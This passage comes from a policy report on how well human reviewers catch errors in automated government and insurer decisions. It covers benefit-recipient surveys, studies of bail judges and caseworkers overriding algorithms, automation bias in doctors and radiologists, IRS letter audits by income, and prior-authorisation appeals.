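| UK, September 2022 | 1,462 (48% recipients) | Public servant or AI | 0–3 weeks of a 4-week wait | 0–20% |
| US, December 2024 | 800 (50% recipients) | One AI system or another | 0–50% of a 40-day wait | 0–50% above a 30% error rate |

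In the two 2022 surveys, participants rated each combination of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others answered from the other group's point of view, with recipients answering as non-recipients and non-recipients as recipients. The British survey asked about Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

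On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved, and Britons would accept 5. Recipients liked the AI less than non-recipients did at every combination of speed and error. The average gap was modest, at 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain.

Non-recipients overestimated recipients' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the American survey and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants earned 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average. Knowing a recipient or having previously claimed other benefits did not noticeably improve their guesses. British recipients' guesses about non-recipients were off by 0.9 points on average, too little to distinguish from no error, but American recipients underestimated non-recipients' willingness by 4.8 points.

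The 2024 survey suggests that recipients' dislike of AI does not come from a greater fear of errors. Recipients gave accuracy slightly less weight than non-recipients did, and gave speed only about half as much weight as non-recipients did. Dong and colleagues think recipients may care about something else that non-recipients overlook, but the survey did not identify it.

The researchers also told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant if the AI refused them. Participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the study, describes the result as a slight increase in trust. The option to appeal may not have changed preferences because an appeal comes only after a refusal, when the claimant has already gone without the money.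 Participants who disliked an AI system tended to say that it would reduce their trust in the government. Extra errors were more closely linked to this loss of trust than slower decisions were.

These results count against the idea that poor people would generally rather deal with a machine. When the British survey described an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average rating among all respondents, including non-recipients, was 45.4, slightly in favour of the public servant. But none of the surveys included an AI that made fewer mistakes than a person, which is the situation Huq has in mind. The surveys also covered new claims that an AI might refuse. Someone who wants a person to handle such a claim may still be glad to have Medicaid renewed without filling in a form.

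The case for less discretion is therefore strongest where a government already has reliable data and uses it to pay people. It doesn't show that claimants can do without a reviewer when an agency uses software to refuse or accuse them. Well-off people often have an accountant or lawyer to call if their tax relief goes wrong, but a benefit recipient whose automatic payment stops may have only the agency's staff to turn to.

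## The view that human reviewers are a weak safeguard at any income

A human reviewer helps a claimant only if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks people usually can't. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that governments treat human reviewers as a safeguard without evidence that they work. If he is right, richer people gain little from reaching a reviewer more easily, and unequal access matters less than Lévesque and other critics believe.

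### What governments ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 documents that tell public bodies how people should oversee algorithms. They include laws and bills from several continents, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by their main demand:

| Main demand | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
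| Limits on decisions that software makes alone | 20 | The GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A token human signature is enough to avoid the limits |
| Officials must keep their discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | Officials often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Human input must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do little |

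Twelve of the laws and bills in the top row also let people ask for human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may lack the means or knowledge to ask. He agrees with the critics of analog privilege on this point, but he also thinks a reviewer is unlikely to improve the decision in most settings, even for people who do ask.

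The seven documents that call for meaningful input suggest that reviewers need the power to disagree with the system, an understanding of how it works, and the habit of weighing all the relevant facts. Green finds evidence against relying on any of these. Judges can already disagree with risk scores, but in several parts of the United States they used this power mostly to detain people whom the software would have released. Explaining how a system works can make people trust its advice more, even when the advice is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

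Green explains these failures using a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, "Ironies of Automation". Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

### How a reviewer can protect the agency

Green's other complaint is that a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court insisted that judges keep their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use one that may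 not change any.

The reviewer can also take the blame for a system's mistakes. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have been more careful, but the chief and the technology companies, not the officers, had chosen the system.

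Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes a similar point about social media moderators, who are responsible for decisions but have little power over the system that sends them posts. He adds that a company with enough staff to examine every decision properly would not need the software. That objection is weaker for benefits, because an agency could let software approve claims and have people examine only the refusals, with far fewer staff.

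Green thinks that even perfect reviewers would lend legitimacy to systems that governments should not use at all, such as facial recognition that police use mainly on Black suspects. This is a good reason not to adopt a system just because people will review its decisions. It doesn't follow that a person the system has wrongly refused would be better off without a reviewer.

### Making the agency prove its case first

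Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first rule out uses that governments should ban outright. It would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Software could make most decisions where it is reliable and the rules leave little to judge. People alone should decide where the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

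The agency would also have to test people and software together. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, then testing the officials who would use the system, and monitoring them after launch. Finally, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that governments should rely on human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that particular use.

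Like Huq's audits, this would protect people who never complain but leave individual mistakes uncorrected. Tests can also mislead. In the Child Benefit case, HMRC's 2024 pilot had experienced staff and an early payroll check, so testing it would have revealed little about the 2025 exercise, which had neither. Green's monitoring after launch would therefore matter as much as approval beforehand.

### Students who corrected the wrong things

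Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested whether people intervene when they should, and summarised the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students saw a short profile of each person and could get a recommended answer from either a statistical model or other humans. The researchers chose the human estimates so that both sources gave almost identical advice, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

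When students had to accept the algorithm's advice unchanged, they chose to use it 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust a badly wrong one, they tended to change it less.

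This supports Green's worry about false security, since the chance to intervene made people keener on the algorithm but did not improve the results. Still, the students saw only a short profile, so they had little chance of knowing which recommendations were least accurate. Sele and Chugunova say the result may depend on a reviewer's expertise and information.

### Judges and caseworkers who overrode the software

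Professionals making real decisions did not do much better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judges received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant before trial. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new offence.

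Judges overrode the software in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it wanted to detain and detained 12% of those it wanted to release. A simple comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to strict judges or to lenient ones, because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

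*effect of discretion = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share*

A positive number means the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have. The last term is hard to measure because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the researchers could use the results of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score to estimate how defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved.

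On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Some 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, had similar experience and politics to their colleagues, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also seemed to make better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

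Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied the same method to a welfare service. Sweden's employment agency uses an algorithm to predict who will find work unaided and who needs a programme such as job-search coaching or training. Rambjer examined 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. If caseworkers pick well, the people they leave to search alone should be those most likely to find a job. Employment in that group was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Caseworkers were therefore sending help to people who needed it less.

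The result is striking because the algorithm was poor. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, against 57% for random guessing, and relied heavily on data about people's postcodes. But the caseworkers' bad judgement probably doesn't fully explain the result. When they wrote that they had overridden the software because someone had good job prospects, they did better than chance. Rambjer thinks they were often pursuing other goals. The agency also told them to consider jobseekers' wishes, so a caseworker could do the job well and still score badly on the test. Even so, their deviations from the algorithm lowered employment overall.

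### Reviewing a language model's advice

Most of this evidence is about scores, but reviewers increasingly see advice in fluent prose. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports experiments in which people judged answers after seeing a language model's guess, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They moved towards the model's guess and became no more accurate overall. But reading arguments about the answer helped them when the model was wrong, which suggests that reviewers should see the case against a recommendation along with the recommendation.

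*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Doctors with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a gap too small to rule out chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Models have improved greatly since, so doctors may now have even less to add on written cases. But somebody had already examined the patients and written down the findings, which is often where a doctor contributes most.

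A model's advice can help people who know less than it does. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, the models' suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists. When the models gave biased answers, much of the gain disappeared. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on American food aid, cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers when its answers were accurate. In both cases, the people the software helps most may be the least able to catch its mistakes.

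Experience gives reviewers some protection against a machine's mistakes, but that protection can be small. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. A language model's confident tone could plausibly make the problem worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

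Other research suggests that laboratory studies overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that did not detect it gave experts tasks from their own field. This is a fair criticism of the older experiments Green cites, but it doesn't explain the results for radiologists and bail judges, who were also experts doing familiar work.

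### Why staff go along with a system they distrust

Reviewers sometimes see that software is wrong and still leave its decision alone, as in the Polish job centres described earlier. Their system scored each interview answer from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose a person's category. People in the third category could apply for very little help. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

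Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why staff rarely overrode a tool they disliked. They point to unclear policy, electronic surveillance, managers and working conditions. Some staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes changed a person's category to match what that person wanted.

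*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, *Journal of European Social Policy*, July 2025) develops this into a general account. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental habits that make people defer to machines. The paper adds four kinds of external influence: government policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. Both studies concern one fairly simple system that Poland has since abandoned, but they show that an agency can cause deference through how it treats its staff, and can therefore reduce it. The experiments on students and doctors could not show this.

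Hidden workarounds also make it harder to check reviewers by counting their overrides, a popular method. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies monitor how often each official rejects the software's advice, since someone who never does is probably not reviewing anything. In Poland, this would have missed staff who changed a person's category without recording an override. Frequent overrides don't prove good review either, as the bail judges show, so an agency would need to know whether the overrides were right.

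Blame may matter as much as workload. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a software recommendation. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying risk predictions stayed the same. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks judges felt safer releasing someone when they could blame the software if things went wrong. The same incentive could work against a benefit claimant, because an official who pays out despite a fraud warning may have to take the blame alone.

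Reviewers also answer to an employer, whose interests may differ from the applicant's. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, ran an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants followed an AI's hiring or lending advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it discriminated. According to the Commission's account of the study, they said in later interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If reviewers have other priorities, giving them more time would not change the outcome for an applicant.

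### When reviewers do help

The clearest condition for useful review is that reviewers know something the software does not. The bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have had such knowledge. Angelova and colleagues also cite research in which AI predictions improved radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's context. In the Child Benefit case, HMRC's staff could use payroll records to expose false matches. A reviewer who sees only the software's inputs is in much the same position as the ETH students.

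Reviewers need time, but there is less evidence on how much it helps. Bail hearings in Angelova and colleagues' study generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges had usually made up their minds from the written report before the defendant appeared by video. Yet the doctors in the 2024 trial averaged around nine minutes a case and still gained little from the model. How reviewers use their time may matter more. Green cites experiments in which people made better decisions if they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the algorithm's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An agency that asks for a written justification only when staff disagree with the software is therefore discouraging them from disagreeing.

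Staff must also be able to disagree without harming their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among several conditions, and recommends telling reviewers exactly what their role is and training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong. But freedom to disagree is not enough, since the bail judges had it and mostly used it badly. Public pressure doesn't seem to help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates barely changed.

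Feedback on results should help people learn when to trust a system, but only if it is complete. Less accurate bail judges drew the wrong lesson from one dramatic failure, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In an experiment that The Parliament Magazine describes, people did not learn to ignore poor advice even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Benefits officials who wrongly refuse a claim may hear about it only if the claimant appeals. Where poorer claimants appeal less, officials will learn least about their mistakes against this group.

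### Whether unequal access still matters

Weak review makes unequal access less important in one sense. In the earlier example, reviewers who noticed half the errors corrected eight cases in the poorer group and 32 in the richer one. If they noticed only 5% of errors, they would correct about one and three. Richer people would still be four times as likely to get a correction, but fixing the software would help both groups far more than equal access would.

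That conclusion assumes that everyone gets the same quality of review. Suppose instead that half of each group reaches a reviewer, but poorer people get hurried reviewers who notice 10% of errors and richer people get careful ones who notice 60%. If both kinds of reviewer reverse four-fifths of the errors they notice, four poorer people and 24 richer people get a correction. If nine-tenths of all reviews are hurried, reviewers overall notice 15% of errors. A study that reported only this average would make review look nearly worthless, although it worked well for the few who got a careful reviewer.

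In the bail results, a tenth of the judges beat the algorithm, which shows that reviewers differ in skill. This isn't evidence that better resources produce better review, because those judges worked in the same court as the others, with the same reports and the same short hearings. It also doesn't show that richer defendants got the better judges, because the court assigned cases almost at random.

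There is firmer evidence that some people, such as the users on Meta's list and the wealthy taxpayers with an HMRC manager, get better-equipped reviewers. Neither Meta nor HMRC has shown that these reviewers make more accurate decisions. There is no comparison of how hurried and well-resourced reviewers handle the same wrongful decisions.

Green's evidence also comes mostly from predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can look up the answer when the decision is made, and the person concerned usually has little chance to challenge the score. Many disputes about benefits are about checkable facts, as the Child Benefit cases were. Reaching a person who will look at the evidence can matter a great deal for such errors, and so can any difference between richer and poorer people in their chances of reaching one.

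## Tax audits: how much human attention each income group gets

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audits rich and poor people under the same law, so its audits are the most direct way to compare how much human attention each group gets. It audits in three ways. In a correspondence audit, the IRS asks for documents by mail. In an office audit, the taxpayer brings the documents to an IRS office. In a field audit, an examiner visits the taxpayer's home, business or tax preparer.

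The fullest figures by income come from *Correspondence Audits* (2022), a chapter of the National Taxpayer Advocate's 2021 report to Congress. The Advocate heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that helps people whose tax problems the agency has failed to solve. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2019, 53% of the IRS's audits of individuals were of people with incomes below $50,000, and the IRS conducted 92% of these by letter. A letter audit of someone in this group took an average of two hours of an examiner's time that year, an office audit 11 hours and a field audit 41 hours.

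All three averages describe people with incomes below $50,000, although they are often read as a contrast between poor and rich. They show how much examiner time depends on the type of audit, and it is linked to income because the two income groups get a different mix of types. The IRS conducted 80% of all individual audits by letter, which implies a share of about two-thirds among people with incomes of $50,000 or more. About 34% of audited people in that group therefore had an office or field audit, compared with 8% in the poorer group. Even if each type of audit took the same time at every income, and both groups had the same split between office and field audits, the better-off group would get two to three times as many examiner hours per audit.

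Few people would want 41 hours of an examiner's attention, since much of it is intrusive scrutiny rather than protection. But a field audit gives an innocent person someone to explain things to, which a letter audit may not.

### How a letter turns into a bill

Most letter audits of poorer people concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low-paid workers and pays more to those with children. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) explains that software does much of the selection. The IRS compares each claim for a child with outside records and the person's past returns. If something looks wrong, it gives the return a risk score, which it uses to help decide whom to audit. The exact criteria are secret.

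The IRS then holds back the refund and sends a letter asking for proof, such as school records showing that a child lives with the claimant. Its Automated Correspondence Examination system moves the case through three steps:

1. The first letter gives the person 30 days to reply.
2. A second letter proposes to cut or refuse the credit, or to charge more tax, and allows another 30 days.
3. A formal notice of deficiency gives the person 90 days to petition the US Tax Court. The IRS waits 105 days before closing the case.

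After about 165 days, the person loses the credit or owes the tax. If they don't reply, no examiner ever looks at the case.

When people do write back, an examiner reads their documents, but no one is in charge of the whole case. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Correspondence Audits* (2021), from its 2020 report, the person who answers the phone generally isn't responsible for the audit's outcome. A 1998 law requires IRS letters to give an employee's name and telephone number, but the first audit letter gives only a general number.

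The IRS defends this arrangement in its replies to the Advocate's 2021 recommendations, published on the Taxpayer Advocate Service's web page *Correspondence Audits*. It says that any examiner who answers the phone can see the case history, and that waiting for one particular person could cause delays. In fiscal 2021, it had about 1,100 examiners for 515,612 new letter audits, or roughly 450 each.

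In fiscal 2019, the phone line for most low-income audits received about 1.1 million calls and had an official answer rate of 40.7%. (The official rate is not simply calls answered divided by calls received, which would be about 36%.) A second line, for letter audits by the division that deals with small businesses and self-employed people, had an official rate of 59.9%. The first line received more than three calls for each new audit and the second about one, although some of the extra calls were probably repeat attempts.

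The division that runs the busier phone line spent 4% of its letter-audit resources on answering calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service estimated that about 6% more staff could bring phone service to an acceptable level. The IRS rejected a target of answering 80% of calls because examiners cannot read letters while they are on the phone.

The two income groups also differed in how often they took part:

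| Fiscal 2019 | Income below $50,000 | Higher incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by letter | 92% | about 66% (calculated from the totals) |
| Audits closed without a response | 35% | 20% |
| Non-responders whose letter came back undelivered | about 14% | under 6% |

Undelivered letters account for about four points of the 15-percentage-point gap between the groups' non-response rates. The type of audit matters more, since a letter is easier to ignore than an examiner. But even if everyone responded to office and field audits, poorer people's greater share of letter audits would produce a gap of only about ten points. The rest must come from other differences between the groups or their cases. For example, poorer people move more often and are more likely to have trouble reading English.

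Professional help could make up for some of this. About 55% of audited low-income taxpayers had paid someone to prepare their return, but only 3% of those audited by mail had a professional to represent them.

### Whether attention changes the outcome

Some people don't reach an official with the authority to settle their case until they go to court. Of 24,700 petitions to the Tax Court in fiscal 2019, 17,700 followed letter audits. IRS appeals officers settled 43% of all petitions, IRS lawyers settled 25%, and judges tried about 1%.

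Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, writes on the blog Procedurally Taxing that in 2012 her office studied a sample of people whose EITC claims the IRS refused after a letter audit but conceded in full after they petitioned the court. During the audit, they had contacted the IRS five times on average, and one had contacted it 21 times. After going to court, 78% produced documents that an appeals officer or lawyer accepted. In 20% of those cases, an examiner had earlier rejected the same documents.

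Everyone in this sample eventually won, so the study can't show how often letter audits go wrong. It also leaves out eligible people who gave up. It does show that persistent people with valid claims could fail to get them accepted in a letter audit. Often they seem to have needed someone to tell them what to send as much as someone with better judgement. In a 2007 survey by the same office, more than a quarter of people who had been through an EITC audit did not understand from the first letter that they were being audited, and more than 70% found the letter difficult.

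In an earlier Taxpayer Advocate study of EITC audits, the IRS left the claim unchanged for 41.5% of people who had a representative and 23.1% of those who did not. This 18-point gap probably overstates how much a representative helps, because people who find one may be better organised or have stronger claims, and representatives can turn down hopeless cases.

The IRS also audits randomly selected returns to learn how accurately people report their taxes. In these research audits, the auditor often phones or meets the taxpayer, and they work out the correct tax together. Only 14.6% of people failed to respond to these audits, compared with more than 40% for EITC letter audits. Personal contact may explain much of the difference, but this comparison can't show how much, because letter audits target returns that look suspicious, and people who know their claim is false have good reason not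 to respond.

Guyton and colleagues dealt with selection more carefully. Among returns with similar risk scores, whether the IRS audited one depended partly on chance, such as how many returns arrived at that point in the season. They compared about 510,000 audited returns from 2008 to 2015 with about 981,000 that the IRS had scored but not audited, and followed the taxpayers for several years. A year later, about 65% of the unaudited taxpayers claimed the credit. The audits lowered that share by about 30 percentage points and cut the average refund by $1,700 to $1,800. Some of the children later appeared on other people's returns, but this offset only part of the fall in claims.

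In more than 90% of these audits, the IRS refused the whole credit, and in slightly more than half it did so because the person had not replied or the letter had not arrived. Many of the refusals were probably right. The IRS has estimated that 43% to 50% of all EITC claimants claim too much, and the audited returns were among the riskiest 6%. But because most of the people audited never agreed to the result or proved their claim, neither the IRS nor the researchers could tell how many were eligible.

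That also makes the fall in later claims hard to interpret. Ineligible people may have learned the rules, or eligible people may have decided that claiming was not worth the trouble. Claims fell by seven to nine points even among people whose credit the IRS had allowed in full, which suggests that the audit itself discouraged some of them from claiming again. This evidence is weaker because audit outcomes were not random, and the drop largely disappeared when the researchers looked at all EITC letter audits. The study also compares letter audits with no audit at all, so it can't show what an assigned examiner would have achieved.

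The Taxpayer Advocate asked the IRS to run a trial that would give some people in letter audits a single examiner once they made contact, and record how they responded. The IRS refused, but agreed to study why poorer people so often fail to reply. The joint group it set up found only that 40% of its sample had not responded, and the Advocate's staff complained that it never got to the reasons.

### How much complexity explains

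Letter audits usually deal with one issue in one year, while a field audit may involve going through a business's accounts. Most of the difference between two hours and 41 hours is therefore likely due to how much there is to examine. Income doesn't explain it well, because both averages come from the same income group. Complexity is probably also part of the reason better-off people more often get an examiner in person, since more of them have businesses or investments. How large a part is unknown, because no figures compare returns of equal difficulty.

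The EITC is more complicated than the IRS implies when it calls letter audits "non-complex." Its official guide runs to 38 pages. Claimants with children must meet rules on age, relationship and residence, which are hardest to apply when parents live apart or a grandparent shares the home. Poorer children are more likely to live in such families. A case that takes an examiner two hours can still be hard for the claimant to prove.

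The IRS tries harder to find people in field audits than in letter audits. Complexity doesn't explain the difference, because the IRS needs a working address in simple cases too. When someone does not respond to a field audit, the examiner must find out why and try to reach them, including by telephone. If a letter comes back, the examiner can search outside records, ask the postal service to trace the person or contact people who may know where they are. For letter audits, the IRS instructed examiners in its 2019 manual not to look for addresses outside the agency's own systems, and nobody had to make a follow-up call.

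The IRS gives practical reasons for the difference. Field examiners have to find people to meet them, while letter audits need no meeting. The formal notice must go to the last address on file, even if the IRS finds a newer one. The IRS now checks that address against the postal service's change-of-address database. It doubts that calling would help, since most Americans ignore unknown numbers. These reasonable points concern the cost and design of letter audits rather than the difficulty of the cases. In 47% of new letter audits in fiscal 2021, the taxpayer did not reply or the letter came back undelivered. Contacting those people would mean taking their cases out of the automated system.

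The lack of an assigned examiner also follows from the audit's design, so it disadvantages everyone audited by letter, including about two-thirds of the better-off people under audit. But poorer people face this disadvantage more often and are the least likely to have an accountant or lawyer who can deal with the IRS for them. IRS procedures can therefore give poorer people less access to a person even if the IRS doesn't sort people by income.

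### Fewer auditors in 2025 and 2026

The IRS hired more auditors under President Biden and focused more on people with higher incomes in fiscal 2024. Audit revenue rose 41% that year, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, which summarises an August 2026 report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration.

Much of this expansion was reversed in 2025. More than 25,000 employees took early retirement or lost their jobs, and the IRS cut its enforcement and collection staff by 27%, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). New audits of individual returns fell by 30% in fiscal 2025, and audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. The IRS closed 497,621 audits of all kinds that year, according to its *Compliance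 presence*. In fiscal 2021, it conducted 659,003 audits of individuals alone.

The division for small businesses and self-employed people stopped opening audits in March 2025 and did not resume before the fiscal year ended in September (Taxgirl, 2026). Staffing changes also disrupted audits in the division for large businesses. The examiners who conduct office and field audits work in these two divisions, so the cuts probably reduced scrutiny of better-off people. But the small-business division also conducts letter audits, some of them on low-income people, and the inspector general found that the cuts affected audits across income groups. The overall totals don't show which group's audits fell most.

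If field audits did fall fastest, the gap in human attention has narrowed without helping poorer people. Suppose the IRS audits 100 better-off people, 34 of them in person, and then loses enough staff to halve the in-person audits. It now audits 83 people, and the in-person share drops from 34% to about 20%, much closer to the 8% in the poorer group. Nobody audited by letter has gained an examiner or a better chance of getting through on the phone. Better-off people who underpaid their tax have gained the most, because they are more likely to keep the money.

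Letter audits are also the easiest kind to continue with fewer staff. In 2021 the IRS put their cost at $150 each, and they need no examiner when nobody replies. This gives the agency a reason to rely on them more, though the 2025 totals don't show whether it has.

Better use of AI to select returns could help poorer people by reducing the number of correct returns that are audited. By Olson's count, the IRS had closed 165,611 audits of EITC claims for the 2018 tax year, and 28,277 (17%) ended with no change to the return. Those people had to produce evidence for claims that were already correct. The IRS also uses AI to select wealthy taxpayers, and announced in 2023 that AI had helped it choose large partnerships to audit. It assigns a team of examiners to a partnership it selects, but sends an EITC claimant a letter.

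Past letter audits may be poor training data for such a system. Guyton and colleagues found that, among the high-risk returns they studied, the likelihood of being selected was a weak predictor of the audit's outcome. So many people fail to reply that the IRS often never learns whether it was right to suspect them. A model that treated every denied claim as false would end up targeting people who don't answer letters, including some who were eligible.

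In its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), the Taxpayer Advocate Service listed telephone service among the ten most serious problems, because the IRS does not measure its quality accurately. The list also included doubts about the independence of the appeals office, but not letter audits. The Service warned that the IRS was entering the 2026 filing season with fewer staff. In late 2025, Congress required the IRS to explain its "math error" corrections more clearly. The IRS can make these corrections, which also affect EITC claims, without opening an audit. The new notices must tell people why their return changed and that they have 60 days to object. That should help them understand a mistake, but they will still need someone at the IRS to correct it.

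## Health coverage: who can get a denial looked at by a clinician

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. They use it to avoid paying for care that patients don't need. The patient's doctor sends the insurer a request with medical evidence, and the insurer approves all of it, approves part of it or refuses. KFF, a health research organisation, found in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that large insurers typically answered within about a day in 2025. KFF thinks this partly reflects their growing use of AI and electronic systems.

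The published figures show what happens after a refusal and how easily patients with different kinds of insurance can get a clinician to review it. They don't separate refusals that software largely determined from those that staff decided themselves.

### The steps after a refusal

Most people on Medicaid are in managed care plans, which private insurers run for a fixed payment per member. Medicare Advantage works similarly for people who choose a private plan over traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. A fixed payment gives the insurer a reason to refuse care, because it keeps what it doesn't spend. Most working-age Americans have insurance through an employer instead.

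In all three groups, the patient or doctor first appeals to the plan that refused the request. If the plan stands by its decision, the next step depends on the type of insurance:

- A Medicaid patient can ask for a state fair hearing before an official such as an administrative law judge. The patient must gather evidence, present the case and wait up to 90 days for an answer, and no medical expert has to take part.
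- A Medicare Advantage plan must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does nothing. If that reviewer also refuses, the patient can appeal twice more and then go to federal court.
- A patient in an employer plan can usually ask for an independent medical review if the refusal rests on a medical judgement. The reviewer's decision binds the plan, but the patient has to request the review.

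Some states also offer Medicaid patients an outside medical review. *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023), a study by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covered 37 states, 14 of which offered this review in 2019. In those 14 states, patients requested it for only 5% of the refusals that their plans had upheld, although reviewers overturned 46% of the refusals they examined. Across all 37 states, only 2% of upheld refusals reached a fair hearing. An automatic review avoids the problem of low use because patients don't need to know that it exists.

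### Denials and reversals in each programme

The inspector general's figures for 2019 allow a comparison between Medicaid and Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the share of Medicare Advantage denials that patients appealed. KFF's figures for 2025 cover the largest insurers and add Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act.

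| | Medicaid managed care | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied, 2019 | 12.5% | 5.7% | no comparable figure |
| Denials appealed, 2019 | 11% | 7.5% | no comparable figure |
| Appealed denials overturned by the plan, 2019 | 36% | 82% | no comparable figure |
| Standard (non-urgent) requests denied, 2025 | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| Appealed denials overturned, 2025 | 47% | 67% | 43% |
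| Automatic outside medical review | No | Yes | No |

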